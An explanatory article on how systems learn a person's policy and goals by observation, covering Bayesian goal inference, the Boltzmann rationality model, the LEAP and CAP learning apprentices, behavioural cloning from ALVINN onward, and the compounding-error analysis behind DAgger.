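# Learning a Person's Policy and Goals by Observation: From Learning Apprentices to AI Assistants

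## What there is to learn from watching a person

A computer system that watches someone work can learn how that person pursues a given goal and which goals the person tends to have. Researchers have built such systems since the 1980s, starting with learning apprentices, interactive programs that acquired knowledge by observing their users during normal use. More recent systems learn from recordings of people at their computers. Searching for a file is a good first example because it is familiar and small enough to work through by hand. A person opens one folder after another, while an assistant watches the clicks and tries to work out which file the person wants.

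*FolderPredictor* (Bao and Dietterich, 2010) described a working Windows program of this kind. The program logged the folder of every file a user opened or saved, and offered three likely folders as shortcuts the next time the user brought up the Open File window. On average, it halved the number of clicks needed to reach a folder, counting one click for each move from a folder to its parent or to one of its subfolders.

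Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) generalize the same folder problem in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. The state, s, is the current situation, here the folder open on the screen. An action, a, is something the person can do in that state, such as opening a subfolder. The goal, g, is the folder the person wants to reach. Fern and colleagues assume that the person picks a goal from a finite list at the start of an episode and keeps it to the end. The assistant, the system that observes and may help, sees the states and the person's actions but never the goal.

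The policy, written π(a|s,g), is the probability of each action in each state for a person who has goal g. The policy need not be good; an assistant can also learn the policy of someone who always takes a roundabout route to the tax folder. The prior over goals is the probability of each goal before the person has acted, and the posterior is that probability once the assistant has taken the person's actions into account.

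A reward function represents what a person wants by giving states or actions numerical scores. In the folder case, each click can score −1 until the person arrives, so the shortest route earns the highest total. A single goal like this is a special case, since a reward function can also express trade-offs. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give the example of a robot navigating around a rug, with separate reward weights for reaching the destination, staying off the rug and keeping the rug clean.

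A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. When an assistant also acts but cannot see the goal, the problem becomes a hidden-goal MDP. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of a person's states and actions. The person need not have meant it as a lesson, so an afternoon of ordinary filing counts.

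### Updating on a click

Suppose the person wants one of three folders. Invoices is inside Office, while Lectures and Exams are inside Teaching. Based on past use, the assistant assigns a prior probability of 0.6 to Invoices, 0.3 to Lectures and 0.1 to Exams. The person now opens Teaching. Someone looking for Invoices would do that 10% of the time, perhaps by mistake, and someone looking for Lectures or Exams would do it 80% of the time.

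The probability that the person has goal g and also takes action a in state s is the product P(g) · π(a|s,g). The assistant has seen a, so it can discard every case in which the person did something else. Dividing each remaining product by their sum makes the probabilities add up to one again:

P(g | s, a) = P(g) · π(a|s,g) / Σ P(g′) · π(a|s,g′)

This is Bayes' rule, with the sum taken over all goals g′. The denominator is the same for every goal, so the posterior for a goal is proportional to its prior times the policy.

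| Folder | Prior | π(open Teaching) | Product | Posterior | Posterior from a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Lectures | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Exams | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.47 |

One click has moved Invoices from the most probable goal to the least probable. The click is equally probable under Lectures and Exams, so the ratio between them is still three to one, as it was in the prior. An assistant that started from a uniform prior would have to choose between those two at random.

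A bad estimate of the policy causes a different kind of error. If the assistant thought the click was equally probable under all three goals, the posterior would equal the prior, and Invoices would stay at 0.6. If it thought that people heading for Invoices never open Teaching, the probability of Invoices would drop to zero and stay there, because zero multiplied by any later likelihood is still zero. So the assistant has to learn both the policy and the prior.

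The update repeats with every action, using the old posterior as the new prior. Suppose the person next opens Exams, with likelihoods of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The posterior becomes about 0.06 for Invoices, 0.26 for Lectures and 0.68 for Exams, so after two clicks Exams is the most likely goal, despite its original prior of 0.1. In Fern and colleagues' model, only the person's actions change these probabilities, because the assistant's actions don't affect the goal. An assistant that sees the screen change but not the click can still update by adding up the probabilities of all the actions that could have produced the change, each weighted by how likely it was to do so.

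Counting is the obvious way to learn both quantities. After each episode, the assistant stores the goal the person reached and the states and actions that led there. The share of episodes that end in Lectures estimates the prior for Lectures, and the share of times a person bound for Lectures opened Teaching estimates one entry of the policy. These estimates converge on the right values, but slowly. A tree of 226 folders, the size in Fern and colleagues' desktop experiment, has about 50,000 pairs of current folder and destination, but the log used for that experiment held only 810 requests to open or save a file.

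### The Boltzmann model

An assistant with so little data needs some assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more probable but mistakes still occur:

π(a|s,g) = exp(β · Q(s,a,g)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s,a′,g))

The sum runs over all actions a′ available to the person, and Q(s,a,g) is the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible towards goal g. β is the rationality parameter, which Fern and colleagues write as K. They use the formula as a first guess at the policy, then correct it using the person's recorded actions.

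In the folder example, someone at the top level who wants Lectures needs two clicks if they open Teaching first, and four if they open Office first, because they have to come back. The values are therefore −2 for Teaching and −4 for Office. If these are the only two options, the chance of a slip depends only on β. Given the original priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so does the posterior after the person opens Teaching.

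| β | Chance of the right folder | Chance of the wrong folder | Invoices | Lectures | Exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

When β is zero, the person clicks at random and the assistant learns nothing from the clicks. In the limit of large β, the person always takes a best action, and a single click can rule out a goal. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the units of reward, because scoring each click at −2 instead of −1 has the same effect as doubling β.

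The right β depends on the person. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, point out that a high value fits a shortest path very well and an erratic one very poorly, while a low value fits most paths moderately and none closely. Guessing too high seems worse than guessing too low. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found, in theory and in experiments, that overestimating β is particularly harmful when a system infers rewards. The table illustrates the harm. A person whose true β is 1, and who wants Invoices, opens Teaching by mistake about one time in eight. An assistant that assumes a β of 3 will then put the chance that the person wants Invoices at 0.4 per cent.

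Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form by assuming that a person settles for choices that are, on average, within some fixed distance of the best. Of all the probability distributions over the options that meet this condition, the Boltzmann distribution has the greatest entropy, meaning that it assumes the least beyond the condition itself. They also apply the formula to whole demonstrations, treating each as a choice among all the courses of behaviour the person could have shown. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that the model is useful but questions its privileged place. People might instead maximise a utility that fluctuates at random, as marketing researchers often assume, and the paper argues that inferring values accurately will take richer models of limited rationality.

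The formula is still in use. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's choices between outputs, and notes that practitioners usually keep β fixed. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), on robots that learn from a few demonstrations, uses two such parameters, one for how well the demonstrator chooses a plan and one for how well they carry it out. With either version, the assistant still can't tell whether a long detour was an error or a sign of a goal it had not considered.

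### Copying, inferring and helping

An assistant can use what it observes in three ways, which are easily confused. The first is to copy the person, which only requires predicting the next action from the present state. Behavioural cloning does this by supervised learning, fitting a predictor to recorded pairs of situation and action, and needs no notion of a goal. Copying makes sense when the assistant can do what the person does and should do it in the person's place. Fern and colleagues observe that we expect a secretary to learn our habits but not to replace us. In the folder case, the person and the program have different actions available. The person clicks on folders and the program chooses which shortcuts to display, so no recording of the person contains an example of that choice.

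Fern and colleagues report that the earlier folder predictor treated the folder problem as supervised learning, so they go too far when they call this approach awkward, if not impossible. However, the predictor learned to predict the destination folder, and it did not revise its prediction when the user ignored the shortcuts.

Inferring the goal is a separate task, and someone can do it without intending to help. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a maze and asked which of three marked goals it was heading for. When the dot went around a wall that had a gap in it, viewers thought it less likely that the dot was heading for a goal it could have reached sooner through the gap. This is the same update as in the folder example, since the detour has a low probability if the dot was heading for that goal.

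To help, the assistant must choose its own action for the person's benefit, and a posterior alone does not determine that choice. After the click on Teaching, for example, the assistant could jump straight to Lectures. If the person wanted Lectures, this saves the one remaining click. If the person wanted something else, it adds a click, so Exams takes two instead of one and Invoices takes four instead of three. With the posterior of 0.16, 0.63 and 0.21, the jump lowers the expected number of remaining clicks from 1.32 to 1.05. With the posterior from the uniform prior, it raises the number from 1.12 to 1.18, so the assistant does better not to jump.

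The assistant also has to serve the person's desires, which is different from sharing them. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) give the example of a robot that learns from a person's mornings that the person wants coffee. The robot should help the person get coffee, not want coffee itself. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of autocomplete tools for programmers, which predict the user's next step when they should complement it. An assistant can even help without inferring a reward function. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase the influence that the person's actions have on the surroundings, though the method must still infer which states the person may be trying to reach. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance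 Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study a more general case, in which the person knows some hidden fact about the world and the assistant must choose well while seeing only the person's actions.

Learning from observation matters to alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems act on what people actually want, because an assistant that must infer what someone wants can infer wrongly and act on the mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin with Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure it has the purpose we really desire. According to the retrospective *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, people in the field in the early to mid 2010s entertained a plan, which they knew to be naive, to infer human values from a large record of human behaviour and train an AI to maximise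 the result. The retrospective reviews *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), which shows how such an inference can go wrong even when the assistant is designed to help. Its simulated people were still learning what they liked, and an assistant that treated them as slightly careless experts could leave them worse off than having no assistant. Some mistakes are easy to correct. When the assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained to help build houses in the game Minecraft made the walls too tall, the player broke one block, and the assistant worked out the correct height and removed the other extra blocks.

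## The first learning apprentices, 1985–1994

In the early 1980s, programmers usually gave a program expert knowledge by writing rules. They interviewed a specialist, drafted rules, tried them on real cases and went back to the specialist for missing rules. The work was slow, and AI researchers came to call this problem the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. A group at Rutgers University ran into it while building VEXED, an editor for designing digital circuits. By 1987 VEXED had about 50 rules, which covered most simple logic circuits in one chip technology. The group estimated that a version useful to professional designers would need somewhat fewer than 1,000.

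Mitchell, Mahadevan and Steinberg (1985), in *LEAP*, proposed that such a program could collect the missing rules from its users. They defined a learning apprentice as a knowledge-based adviser that learns by analysing the steps its users contribute in normal use. Designers use the program to finish a circuit, and any teaching is a by-product, so it has to be useful before it has learned much. Otherwise nobody will use it and it will have nothing to observe. VEXED was useful even with an incomplete set of rules because designers could do any step by hand when no rule suited them, and those manual steps were the ones for which it most needed new rules.

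### LEAP and the three NOR gates

In VEXED, the designer works from the top down, specifying what a module (a block of the circuit) must compute and then splitting it into smaller modules until only basic components are left. Each rule describes one way to split a module. For instance, one rule applies when a module's output depends on an input from an earlier moment. It divides the module into a memory, which holds the earlier value, and a second module that uses the value. When the designer chooses a module, VEXED lists the rules that apply to it. The designer can pick one or draw the circuit by hand.

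LEAP, the learning apprentice attached to VEXED, learns from the circuits that designers draw by hand. In Mitchell and colleagues' example, a module has four inputs, here called a, b, c and d, and must compute (a OR b) AND (c OR d). The obvious circuit has two OR gates feeding an AND gate. The designer overrides the program's suggestion and uses three NOR gates instead. A NOR gate outputs true only when both inputs are false. The first takes a and b, the second takes c and d, and the third takes the outputs of the other two.

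A designer could do this to use fewer gates. In the chip technology that VEXED covered, an OR gate is a NOR gate followed by an inverter, and an AND gate is a NAND gate followed by an inverter. The obvious circuit therefore takes six elementary gates, while the designer's circuit takes three.

LEAP does not know the designer's reason and does not ask for it. It first tries to prove that the circuit computes what the specification requires, using its theory of how circuits behave and the laws of Boolean algebra:

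NOR(NOR(a, b), NOR(c, d))

= NOT(NOT(a OR b) OR NOT(c OR d))

= NOT NOT(a OR b) AND NOT NOT(c OR d)

= (a OR b) AND (c OR d)

The second line replaces each NOR with its definition. The third applies De Morgan's law, by which NOT(x OR y) equals (NOT x) AND (NOT y). The fourth cancels the double negations, and the result matches the specification.

LEAP then goes back over the proof to find out which features of the example it needed. The example is full of details that played no part, such as the names of the inputs and the purpose of the rest of the circuit. The proof did not even need a to be a single input. It would go through unchanged if a stood for a longer expression, such as (p AND q). It did need the specification to be an AND of two ORs, and it needed the three gates to be NOR gates connected in this way. LEAP keeps those features, drops the rest and stores a general rule:

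IF a module must compute (f₁ OR f₂) AND (f₃ OR f₄), where f₁ to f₄ are any Boolean functions,

THEN one way to build it is to feed f₁ and f₂ into one NOR gate, f₃ and f₄ into another, and both outputs into a third.

The next time a designer has to build a module of this form, the new rule appears in the list with the others.

One example was enough, but a program that learned only by comparing examples would have needed more. Four inputs allow 65,536 different Boolean functions, and a program with no theory could not tell from a single circuit whether the three NOR gates would work for all of these functions, for one of them, or only when the inputs had particular names.

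### Explanation-based generalisation

A year later, *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) set out a general form of this method, intended to unify several existing approaches. The program starts with a definition of a concept, one example of it, a domain theory (facts and rules about the subject), and a criterion for which terms the finished rule may use. Without this criterion, the program could return the definition it started with, which is correct but may not help it recognise new cases quickly.

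Their simplest example is about safely stacking a red box on an end table. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1. The theory includes the facts that weight is volume times density, that an end table weighs 5 unless there is reason to think otherwise, and that an object can safely go on top of a heavier one. The program proves that this box can safely go on this table because its weight, 0.1, is less than 5. It then replaces the particular objects and numbers with variables wherever the proof allows. The resulting rule is that any object whose volume times density is less than 5 can safely go on an end table. The rule does not include the box's colour because the proof does not depend on it.

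In LEAP, the concept is a correct way to build a given module, the example is the designer's circuit, and the theory is the program's knowledge of circuits and logic. The finished rule must use terms that VEXED can check directly against a new specification.

A program of this kind learns only what its theory already implied. LEAP could in principle have found the three NOR gates by searching through what its theory allows, but there are far too many circuits to search. The designer picks out one that someone thought worth building. LEAP therefore gets the rules it considers from observing a person, and uses proof to decide whether to accept them. If the designer had unusual habits, LEAP's collection of rules would be unusual too, though every rule would still be valid.

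### Mistakes and poor designs

The proof also protects LEAP from its users' mistakes. Suppose the designer uses an OR gate in place of the first NOR gate. The circuit now computes NOT(a OR b) AND (c OR d), which is false when a and c are true, although the specification requires true. LEAP cannot prove that the circuit is correct, so it learns nothing from it. This safeguard is stricter than the Boltzmann model because it does not depend on any assumption about how often designers make mistakes, and an error would fail the proof even if a thousand designers made it.

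The safeguard depends on the theory being complete and correct. If the theory lacks a fact that the designer relied on, LEAP will reject a correct circuit and learn nothing from it, and if the theory contains an error, LEAP may accept a faulty circuit. Few subjects have a theory as complete as Boolean logic, and even reasoning from Boolean logic could be slow. After each step in the design of a full adder, a circuit of about 20 modules at transistor level, VEXED needed five to ten minutes to work out what the step implied for the rest of the design.

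A more serious gap is that a correct circuit can still be a bad one. About ten teams of students used VEXED for a homework assignment in chip design. Bugs in the program stopped a few teams. The others designed working circuits, but some of these circuits used many more transistors than they needed. If the students had drawn them by hand while LEAP watched, each would have passed the proof, and LEAP would have added the wasteful method to its list of valid options.

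The Rutgers group had deliberately separated these two questions. VEXED's rules describe correct ways to build a module and leave the choice among them to the designer. This made the rules much easier to learn by observation. LEAP can learn that three NOR gates work from one circuit and a proof. Learning when a designer should prefer them would require information about area, speed and what the rest of the design requires, and the drawing does not contain all of this. The separation also made the program harder to use. The students complained that they could not easily tell what the rules did, and even an experienced designer had to think hard to get a good circuit out of the program.

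The later version of LEAP addressed part of the second question. *An Apprentice-Based Approach to Knowledge Acquisition* (Mahadevan, 1993) describes two learning methods, one for finding correct ways to split a module and the other for ranking them. The ranking method works with an incomplete theory that contains determinations, which are statements that some facts fix another fact, without giving its value. For example, a theory might include the determination that a gate's type and number of inputs fix its area. A program that learns the area of one two-input NOR gate can then apply it to all other two-input NOR gates. LEAP used this method both to fill in parts of its theory of circuit cost and to learn which option to recommend.

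The ranking rules seem more vulnerable to human error than the others. Where the theory of cost has gaps, the program has to fill them from what it observes, without independent proof that the designer chose the better option.

Mahadevan also tested how much hand-written knowledge LEAP could replace. LEAP learned a significant subset of a hand-written knowledge base for Boolean circuit design, though the experiments also revealed some limitations. This is good evidence that observation can supply rules an expert would otherwise have to write. But someone first had to write the theory LEAP used in its proofs, which offsets some of the work saved. Writing such a theory makes sense in circuit design, where a modest number of logical laws can justify a large number of design rules.

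### CAP, the calendar apprentice

No laws comparable to Boolean algebra imply that a professor's meetings with students should last an hour or take place in her office. *Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) describes an apprentice for this kind of problem, the Calendar Apprentice (CAP). Because CAP could not prove a general rule from one example, it had to find regularities in many.

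From June 1991, a secretary at Carnegie Mellon University used CAP to manage a faculty member's calendar. When the secretary entered a meeting, CAP asked for details such as the attendees, duration and location, and suggested values for some of them. The secretary could accept a suggestion or type something else. Either way, CAP recorded the meeting and the value the secretary chose, so it got training data from ordinary use, without the secretary having to explain why a suggestion was wrong.

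Every night, CAP learned new rules from the latest 180 meetings by building decision trees, which predict a value through a series of tests on recorded features. A tree for meeting length might first test whether the person attending is a student, and then whether anyone else is coming. Each path from the first test to a prediction makes one rule, such as "if the only person attending is a student, suggest 60 minutes". CAP added the new rules to those it already had and ranked them by how accurately they predicted later meetings.

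The ranking matters because a rule can fit past meetings by accident. If four meetings happened to take place in the same room, a rule that covers only those four will fit them perfectly. Checking the rule against later meetings tests whether the pattern was real. This check is somewhat like the proof in LEAP, but the standard is different. LEAP rejects whatever it cannot prove correct, whereas CAP has no definition of a correct meeting and judges a rule by how well it predicts what the secretary will enter, including any bad habits.

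CAP was meant to relieve people of writing rules, and the group's first tests, on two features of meetings, suggested that its learned rules performed about as well as hand-written ones.

Rules learned from past meetings can go out of date, most obviously between semesters, when teaching timetables and regular meetings change. Learning from the latest 180 meetings was supposed to keep the rules up to date, but for someone with ten meetings a week, those meetings span 18 weeks. Two weeks into a new semester, 160 of the 180 would still come from before the change. Using fewer meetings would let the rules adapt sooner, but each rule would be based on fewer examples.

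In *Empirical Support for Winnow and Weighted-Majority Algorithms*, Blum (1997) tested the two algorithms on the same calendar problem and found them faster and more accurate than CAP's decision trees. Weighted-Majority lets many simple predictors vote and reduces a predictor's weight when it makes a mistake. Winnow also adjusts weights by multiplying them, and it is good at finding the few relevant features among many irrelevant ones.

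Multiplying weights lets a program adapt quickly when a person's habits change. If one predictor always puts the weekly group meeting in last semester's room, and each mistake halves its weight, three wrong predictions leave it with an eighth of its former influence. After the same three meetings, a decision tree that gives equal weight to the last 180 would still be learning from 177 older ones. Blum also examined concept drift, the term researchers use for such changes in what the program has to predict. His algorithms were more accurate than CAP's decision trees, so the trees had not reached the limit of what a program could predict from these calendars.

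### When to stay silent

Because CAP's rules had track records, it could make suggestions using only the most reliable ones and leave the other fields blank. For example, a hypothetical program of this kind might be right 95% of the time if it made suggestions for 33% of meetings, but 67% of the time if it made them for all meetings.

In 100 meetings, the cautious setting gives about 31 right suggestions and 2 wrong ones, while the other setting gives 67 right and 33 wrong. Of the 67 extra suggestions, about 36 are right and 31 are wrong. They save the secretary a little work overall if a wrong suggestion adds about as much work as a right one saves, but they create more work than they save if it adds twice as much.

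A wrong suggestion in a calendar probably does little harm, because the secretary would have had to type the value anyway and only needs to notice the error. A mistake would do much more harm in a program that sent out invitations by itself. At 95% accuracy, suggestions break even when a mistake does 19 times as much harm as a success does good. At 67% accuracy, they break even when it does about twice as much. Blum found that Winnow could balance accuracy and coverage well on the calendar problem, so a program does not need decision trees to stay silent when unsure.

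### What CAP needed from its users

Mitchell and colleagues conclude from their experience with CAP that success depends on two conditions. The first is that a habit must last longer than the program takes to learn it. If a professor's schedule changes every 15 weeks and CAP needs 10 weeks to learn the new one, it will be useful for 5 weeks and then have to start again. A faster learning method helps, and so does a user with more meetings, but if the schedule is different every week, there is no lasting habit for CAP to learn.

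The second condition is that the program must be able to observe what causes the person's decisions. Suppose that 60% of a professor's meetings with students are 30-minute progress checks and the other 40% are hour-long meetings to plan a paper. If the calendar does not record the purpose, CAP cannot distinguish the two kinds of meeting. The best it can do is suggest 30 minutes every time, which will be right in 60% of cases however many meetings it observes. The professor would appear from the data to depart from her usual practice in the other 40%, even though she is perfectly consistent.

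The two conditions can conflict. Recording more features makes it more likely that the real cause is among them, but it also gives the program more patterns to test, so it may need more meetings to find the right one. An algorithm such as Winnow suits the problem partly because it can tolerate many irrelevant features.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose pooling the data of several users. If ten people share a habit, such as attending the same weekly seminar, their calendars together provide examples ten times as fast as one calendar. The program could then learn the habit well before the semester ends and make sensible suggestions to a new colleague with an empty calendar. Pooling doesn't help the program learn habits that only one person has, and it may hide them if the program gives everyone's meetings equal weight. It also doesn't help with the second condition. If no calendar records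 the purpose of a meeting, ten times as many meetings will only make the estimate of the same 60% more precise.

### Decisions without hidden goals

Neither LEAP nor CAP represents a hidden goal with a probability. In LEAP, the designer states the immediate goal by writing down what each module must compute before building it, but the reason for preferring one correct circuit to another remains hidden. LEAP's later ranking rules address this preference, but they recommend an option without estimating how likely it is that this designer cares about speed more than area. The rules for correct circuits also treat a method that every designer uses the same as one that a single designer tried once, because the proof is equally valid for both.

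CAP does work with frequencies, but they are frequencies of decisions. In the notation used earlier, it estimates the probability of an action in a situation, P(a|s). If the person's choice also depends on a goal, this quantity mixes together what the person would do under each goal:

P(a|s) = Σ P(g|s) · π(a|s,g)

In the professor example, the goal is the purpose of the meeting. The 60% probability of a 30-minute meeting combines a prior of 0.6 that the meeting is a progress check with a policy of always giving progress checks 30 minutes. CAP can learn this probability without learning the prior or the policy. The probability would be the same if the professor had only one purpose and chose 30 minutes at random 60% of the time, so we cannot tell from a CAP rule's accuracy which explanation is true.

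To help fill in a calendar, CAP may only need to predict what the secretary will do, because its most helpful suggestion is whatever the secretary was about to type. This is much like behavioural cloning. Fern and colleagues later contrasted imitating people with assisting them, but CAP is an exception because it can assist the secretary by predicting the secretary's own actions.

The missing goal starts to matter when the program could help in some other way. Suppose the secretary changes the suggested 30 minutes to an hour, which, given the professor's habits, means the meeting is for planning a paper. An assistant that represented the meeting's purpose could then propose inviting the co-authors or attaching the latest draft. CAP would instead store the hour as another example and use it that night to revise its rules for meeting length.

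## Learning to copy a person's behaviour, from 1989

Behavioural cloning extends CAP's approach to tasks in which the program acts on its own predictions. It learns a policy, π(a|s), that does not take a goal as input. When a program steers a van or flies an aircraft, each mistake changes the situation it must handle next.

### Prediction as the training objective

The usual objective is the log loss, which for N recorded pairs of situation and action is:

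L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ)

A policy that gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11 for that pair, and one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Training lowers the average loss. The professor's student meetings last 30 minutes in 60% of cases. Predicting 30 minutes with probability 0.5 gives an average loss of 0.693, and predicting it with probability 0.9 gives 0.984. The average loss is lowest, at 0.673, when the probability is exactly 0.6. Minimizing the log loss therefore trains the program to match the person's actual frequencies, even if the hour-long meetings were all mistakes.

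*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) was an early demonstration that this kind of supervised learning could control a vehicle. ALVINN was a small neural network that used a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and readings from a laser range finder to choose a steering direction. Pomerleau trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each labelled with the correct steering direction, rather than on a person's driving. It then drove a converted van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the Carnegie Mellon campus. Training took half an hour, while colleagues who programmed the image processing by hand had needed months to reach a similar level.

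Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version of the network that learned from a human driver. Someone drove the van at about 4 miles per hour while the network trained on the camera images, with the driver's current steering direction as the target. After five minutes, the network could steer the van by itself at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. He represented the target as a set of values over possible steering directions, highest at the driver's direction and falling off on either side. He compared this to a probability distribution over directions, so the network's output was close to an estimate of π(a|s).

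The network will sometimes drift from the middle of the road, but a driver who stays there never shows it how to get back. Pomerleau dealt with this by shifting each image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and adjusting the steering target to match. This turned each image into 15, most of them showing the van in positions the driver had never put it in. He also discarded some stored images at random so that examples of bad steering would not build up in the training set.

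Pomerleau calculated the steering for the shifted images, which nobody had demonstrated, by assuming that a driver who was off course would want to return. He therefore supplied part of the goal himself. This worked because staying on a road is a simple goal and the geometry is well understood. It is much harder to say what a shifted version of someone's filing would look like, or what the person would do in it.

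### When the goal changes

Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992), in *Learning to Fly*, applied cloning to a task with several goals. Three pilots each flew a simulated Cessna through the same flight plan thirty times, while the simulator logged the instruments and controls. From these logs, the group built decision trees, of the kind CAP used, to set each control. As van Lent and Laird explain in *Learning by Observation in a Complex Domain*, the initial trees, trained on the whole flight, failed because a pilot responds differently to the same instrument readings when taking off and when levelling out at 2,000 feet. Sammut's group then divided the plan into seven stages and trained a separate tree for each of the four controls in each stage. With these 28 trees, the program took off, followed the plan and landed.

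In the notation used earlier, the first trees estimated P(a|s), which averages the pilot's behaviour over all the stages. The 28 trees estimated π(a|s,g), with the stage as the goal g. The researchers knew g because they had written the flight plan, so the program did not have to infer it. They also kept the pilots' logs separate, since different pilots reached the same goal in different ways.

The program flew more smoothly than the pilots it had learned from. Sammut and colleagues called this the clean-up effect. The trees captured what a pilot generally did and left out the small corrections that varied from flight to flight. Copying can remove rare or random errors, but not an error that a pilot makes on every flight, because nothing in the log distinguishes that error from technique.

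The trees were useless for a different flight plan or aircraft. In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut later had the program separately learn the settings a pilot was aiming for and the skill of reaching them. It could then reuse the manoeuvres it had learned on a flight path that included new manoeuvres.

In Van Lent and Laird's Observo-Soar (1998), by contrast, the expert declares each goal when starting it and again on finishing. Observo-Soar finds which sensor readings changed just before each declaration and makes those changes the conditions of a rule for starting or ending the goal. For example, when the expert declared take-off complete, the aircraft had just reached its target heading, altitude and speed, and Observo-Soar correctly made those three changes the conditions for ending the take-off goal.

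Another rule shows how little of the expert's reasoning the program captured. The expert switched to the next leg of the flight once the aircraft was within 3,000 metres of a given position. Observo-Soar recorded the switch at 2,987 metres and made that exact distance a condition. On a second flight, it added the new distance as an alternative. The figure of 3,000 was among its inputs, but it had no way of relating the measured distance to that figure.

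Van Lent and Laird judged eight of the nine rules the system learned to be reasonable versions of the expert's knowledge. However, the "expert" was another program, TacAir-Soar, and the sensor readings used that program's own vocabulary. TacAir-Soar also declared its goals at the moment it changed them, which few people would want to do for their computer. Human pilots react late or anticipate, and in either case the latest change in the sensor readings would not explain what they did.

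### Programming by demonstration

Researchers in programming by demonstration tried to automate repetitive work by having software write a small program from a few examples. Allen Cypher's Eager (1991) monitored people's actions in HyperCard, an Apple application for linked cards of text and pictures, to detect repeated sequences of actions. When it found one, it highlighted in green the item it predicted the person would select next. After a few correct predictions, the person could let Eager finish the task.

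SMARTedit, by Tessa Lau and colleagues, did something similar for text editing, except that the user deliberately recorded a demonstration. It kept track of every program in a limited editing language that would have produced the same changes. Suppose a user moves the cursor to the word "Total" on line 12. The program could be "go to line 12" or "go to the next 'Total'". If the user next moves to "Total" on line 31, SMARTedit rules out the first program.

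Two examples are enough here because few programs in the language fit them. Behavioural cloning usually makes weaker assumptions about the form of the policy, so it needs more data. SMARTedit's explanation of an action also carries over to a new document, unlike a table of cursor positions. But the program represents only a procedure and contains no information about why the user wanted to visit the totals.

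### How small errors add up

A cloned policy can look accurate in tests but fail in use. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) puts a bound on how badly it can fail. Suppose a task has T steps, and the policy makes a mistake with probability ε per step in situations the person would have reached. A mistake may lead to a situation the person never reached, where the policy has no training data, so in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong.

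If the first mistake comes at step 1, all T steps are lost. If it comes at step 2, T − 1 are lost, and so on. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε, so:

expected mistakes ≤ ε · [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε · T(T + 1)/2

This is at most T²ε, which is how researchers usually quote the result. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the sum is 50.5 mistakes. The exact figure is lower if each step carries an independent 1% risk, because a first mistake can happen only once. The chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps is then 63%, and the expected total is about 37. A policy that recovered immediately from each mistake would make one mistake on average.

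| Steps | Mistakes with immediate recovery | Mistakes with no recovery | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |

From 10 to 20 steps, the number of mistakes without recovery almost quadruples, which is roughly what we would expect if mistakes grow with the square of the number of steps. By 100 steps growth has slowed, since no policy can make more than 100 mistakes in 100 steps. The no-recovery column is a worst case. The actual damage depends on how different the new situation is and whether the policy can recover. For example, a van that drifts a little on a wide road still has the road in view.

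### Asking the person for corrections

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed collecting the missing data. Its method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. It then lets that policy act and records the situations it reaches. For each situation, the person gives the action they would have taken. DAgger adds these answers to the original data, trains a new policy on all of it and repeats. In early rounds, the person can take over part of the time, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the data with situations that a better one would never reach.

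The benefit depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. Let u be the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the person takes over immediately. If the policy's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost over T steps is at most uTε. With 100 steps, a 1% error rate and a u of 3, the extra cost is at most 3. If nobody could recover from a mistake, such as driving off a cliff early on, u is about as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

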